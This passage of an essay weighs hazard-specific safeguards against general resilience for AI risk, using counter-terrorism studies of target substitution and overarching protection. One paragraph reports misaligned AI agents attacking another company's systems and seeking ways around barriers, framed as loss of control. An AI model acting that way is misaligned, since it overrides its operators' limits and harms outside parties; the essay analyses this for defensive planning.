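Some measures reduce both a named hazard and risk in general. Offline backups that a company regularly tests might remove 40% of the risk from hacking and 2% of every other risk, because they also help after a fire or a mistake by an AI agent. If hacking makes up 12% of total risk, backups remove 0.4 × 12 + 0.02 × 88, or about 6.6% of the total. A specialised safeguard that halves only the hacking risk would remove 6%, and a general measure that cuts every risk by 5% would remove 5%. On these numbers, backups remove the most risk when hacking's share is between about 8% and 17%. The specialised safeguard removes more above that range, and the general measure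 removes more below it.

Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, analyses a similar overlap in public health, where the threats include both deliberate pathogen attacks and natural outbreaks. People can support this kind of spending without agreeing on how much of the risk comes from unlisted hazards, which removes much of the disagreement.

### Target hardening and overarching protection

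Researchers have built fuller versions of this calculation for counter-terrorism. *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection* (Haphuriwat and Bier, 2011) compares target hardening, which protects one site, with measures that protect every site at once, such as border security, public health, emergency response and intelligence. The model also covers natural disasters. Haphuriwat and Bier applied it to critical assets in Wisconsin, and in some cases its allocation was substantially better than the historical one. The assets' risk scores were all between 43 and 56, so no single asset dominated.

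Yolmeh, Baykal-Gürsoy and Bier (2023), in *A Decomposable Resource Allocation Model with Generalized Overarching Protections*, extend this approach to measures that cover one city or a group of cities. An attacker has to get through every layer, so the expected damage from an attack on an asset is

V × P(hardening) × P(city) × P(country)

where V is the asset's value and each P is the chance of breaching that layer. This is why general measures can be so powerful, because a better country-level layer reduces the damage at every asset behind it.

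Each P falls with spending x according to (α / (α + x))⁷, where α reflects how expensive the protection is. Spending an amount equal to α cuts the chance of a breach to 1 in 128. In their base case α is 0.01 for hardening one asset and 0.1 for a city-wide measure. The same reduction therefore costs ten times as much for the city as for a single asset, and the two cost the same in a city with ten assets. (The match with the ten equal hazards above is a coincidence of the numbers.)

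They report several conditions that change the best split:

- As the number of assets in each city rises, money moves from hardening to the broader measures, until the split settles.
- As hardening becomes less cost-effective, money moves the same way.
- As country-level protection becomes less cost-effective, money moves away from it and into the other two kinds.

As the number of cities grew, the share spent on hardening first rose and then fell. When Yolmeh and colleagues reduced α for city-wide measures from 0.1 to 0.075, the pattern changed for both hardening and city-wide measures. They were studying bridges and public buildings, which engineers understand much better than they understand AI, and still warn that such parameters are "often not known with certainty".

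In other models, the defender does best by mixing specific and general protection. In *Individual versus overarching protection and attack of assets*, Hausken (2014) finds that under reasonable assumptions a defender prefers to have both individual and overarching protection, because the attacker must breach both. In *Special versus General Protection and Attack of Two Assets*, Hausken (2019) finds that a defender should combine general protection with special protection for one asset when special protection for that asset is cheaper than both general protection and special protection for the other asset. For AI, this suggests taking the cheap specific measures, such as screening DNA orders, even if most of the budget goes to general resilience.

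### Attackers who change targets

So far we have assumed that addressing one hazard leaves the others unchanged, but this is often false when people cause harm on purpose. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and a 1978 study by William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years, which looks like a clear success for a hazard-specific safeguard.

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) also studied other kinds of attack, using quarterly counts of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and a statistical method that tracks how several series move together and whether they shift when a policy begins. After the detectors were installed, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers barricaded themselves in with hostages rose. The University of Alabama's *Researchers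 Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes a one-for-one shift into similarly complex attacks, such as kidnappings.

Economists call this substitution. The detectors may still have reduced harm overall, because a hijacking can endanger hundreds of passengers, while a kidnapping often involves one victim. Enders and Sandler also found complements, meaning kinds of attack that rise and fall together, so a measure against one can reduce another. The evidence is thin. A review of counter-terrorism research started with more than 20,000 documents and found only seven studies that met its minimum standards, according to Chicago Policy Review's *The Billion Dollar Question* (2016). Those studies also linked metal detectors to fewer hijackings and more attacks of other kinds.

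Reducing the damage from only some hazards may not help if an attacker can switch to another. Suppose an attacker can choose among ten routes, each of which would cause 100 units of damage, and always takes the most damaging one. Halving the damage from nine of them does not reduce the total, because the attacker uses the tenth. Halving all ten cuts the damage to 50, which is better than the 60 that ten units of general effort would leave. But if there is an equally damaging eleventh route that nobody has listed, the damage stays at 100. Even a small share of unlisted hazards therefore matters much more with this kind of attacker than with hazards that do not adapt, where partial coverage still reduces the damage.

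Real attackers are less flexible. They have particular skills and grudges, and some give up. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) adds these complications to a model in which the defender doesn't know which targets the attacker values most. In Bier's example, screening shipping containers at the ports that send 80% of them to the United States may achieve nothing if attackers can use the ports that send the other 20%. Similarly, making every building of more than 100 storeys invulnerable would barely help if attackers switched to buildings of 99.

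Bier concludes that defending a large number of similar targets one by one is hopeless. The defender should either concentrate on the few that are most likely to be attacked or make attacks harder in general, for example through better intelligence. Applied to AI, her result supports a short list of named hazards if attackers strongly prefer a few targets, and broad measures if they do not.

Bier also finds that too much protection for a minor target can make things worse by sending attackers to a more valuable one. The defender in her model usually does better by announcing its defences, because attackers who see that the best targets are well guarded may choose less damaging ones or give up. This partly answers the worry that a public threat list steers attackers to whatever it omits, since publication helps if the list covers the worst hazards, though it may do harm if it covers only lesser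 ones. She allows exceptions, such as air marshals, who cannot be on every flight and deter more attacks if nobody knows which flights they are on.

When separate owners protect their own sites, each ignores the risk it pushes onto its neighbours. In Bier's model, they spend more in total than a single planner would, and much of that money only moves attacks from one site to another. AI companies could have a similar problem, since a model's refusal to write malware protects its developer's reputation even if criminals switch to another model. Computer security often has the opposite effect, since a company that keeps a virus off its own machines also protects everyone those machines might have infected.

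### Why accidents are different

When engineers replace a faulty valve in a power station, or a company stops its AI agents from deleting databases, nobody gains a reason to cause a different accident. Each accident safeguard therefore keeps its full value even when the list of hazards is incomplete, and the original rule applies.

People can offset some of the gain from a safety measure by exposing themselves to more risk. Bier describes an argument by Nathaniel Keohane and Richard Zeckhauser that when a government makes a city safer, more people move there, and under certain conditions the extra exposure cancels the benefit. She considers their assumptions idealised but expects a weaker version of the effect in practice. A firm might likewise give a more reliable AI agent access to more of its accounts. But the firm benefits from that access and decides how much to give, whereas it neither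 benefits from nor controls how a determined attacker responds to its defences.

Misaligned AI agents complicate the division between accidents and attacks. Nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to attack Hugging Face, so for the company it was an accident. But the agents behaved like attackers, looking for ways around barriers. Blocking nine routes out of ten may therefore do very little to prevent loss of control, which is another reason to prefer confinement and an off switch.

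### How poorly the quantities are known for AI

The answer depends most on the ratio g / t. Once a listed hazard's share falls below this ratio, the next unit of effort should go to general resilience instead. There seem to be no published measurements of g or t for AI. If t could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 and g from 0.01 to 0.1, the break-even share runs from 2% to 100%. At 2%, specific effort should continue until even minor listed hazards are nearly gone, while at 100% all effort should be general from the start. Careful people could choose values at either end of these ranges without making an obvious mistake.

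A developer can count the dangerous requests a filter blocks, which makes t look like the easier of the two to measure, but this count overstates the harm prevented if some blocked users get the same help elsewhere. If a filter stops 90% of requests and two-thirds of the people it stops do so, it prevents 30% of the harm. The value of t therefore depends on the share of blocked users who find help elsewhere, which probably changes as open-weight models catch up.

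The evidence on g is worse. Studies of COVID-19 suggest that preparedness helped, but they do not show how much protection a given sum would buy, and g could be quite different for an AI emergency. Unannounced drills would measure only how fast services recover. Converting that into a fraction of catastrophic risk would still require guessing how often service failures lead to catastrophe.

Estimates of the unlisted share range from a few per cent to around two-fifths. They are mostly personal judgements, and no experiment can measure the share directly. It has a fairly modest effect on the order of spending when hazards are fixed, as the difference between fourteen specific units and six shows, but it could determine the outcome against an opponent who finds the one route left open.
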